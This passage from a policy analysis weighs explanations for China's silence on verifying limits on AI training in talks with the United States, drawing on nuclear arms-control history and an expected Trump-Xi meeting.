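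Official texts have adopted only some of the scientists' language. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 asks for red lines, as the scientists do, but leaves out their demand for verification. In July, Graylin thought Chinese regulators cared mostly about information control. He therefore expected that proposals about losing control of AI would probably fail and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. His view predates TC260's Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay, so official interest in loss of control may have grown since. The incident channel and the May protocol still fit his prediction better than the scientists' plans do.

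### Which explanation fits best

China has been silent about verification mostly because the talks are new. The dialogue under Trump began only in September 2026, to exchange views, and governments rarely discuss how to check a limit before one of them has proposed it. American officials have not publicly asked for verification in these talks either, even though they openly describe AI as a race for supremacy. If higher stakes lead a government to want stronger checks, they should want strong checks on China. Since both governments are equally silent, though one describes a race and the other an economic engine, their silence is very weak evidence of what either believes.

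The older record is the best guide to what China would do in more serious talks, and it suggests the caution of a weaker party. A dislike of inspection explains part of that record, including the fight over votes in the test ban and probably the questioning of Nvidia, but it does not explain why China wanted satellites in the test-ban network. A country with fewer satellites and warheads has reason to want both shared monitoring of stronger countries and protection from their intelligence agencies.

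The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because the United States has several times as many warheads as China, but its best AI models are only about half a year ahead. If China's position on AI comes from being behind, it should soften as the gap closes. But China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and still refuses to negotiate, which gives some reason to doubt that its position on AI will soften. Secrecy may have become a habit, or China may still consider 600 warheads too few to start negotiating.

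The explanation with the least support is that Chinese leaders see little at stake. If they thought a secret American training run would do them little harm, they could offer a lightly verified limit in exchange for chips. They have not publicly made such an offer, though a government that saw no danger in frontier models might also see no point in limiting them. The priorities Graylin heard in Shanghai are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with a shortage of chips.

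Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unlike another promise to keep talking, an American offer of a common limit on AI training would help distinguish between these explanations, because China would then have to say how closely it wanted to monitor American data centres and what it would let Americans see in its own.
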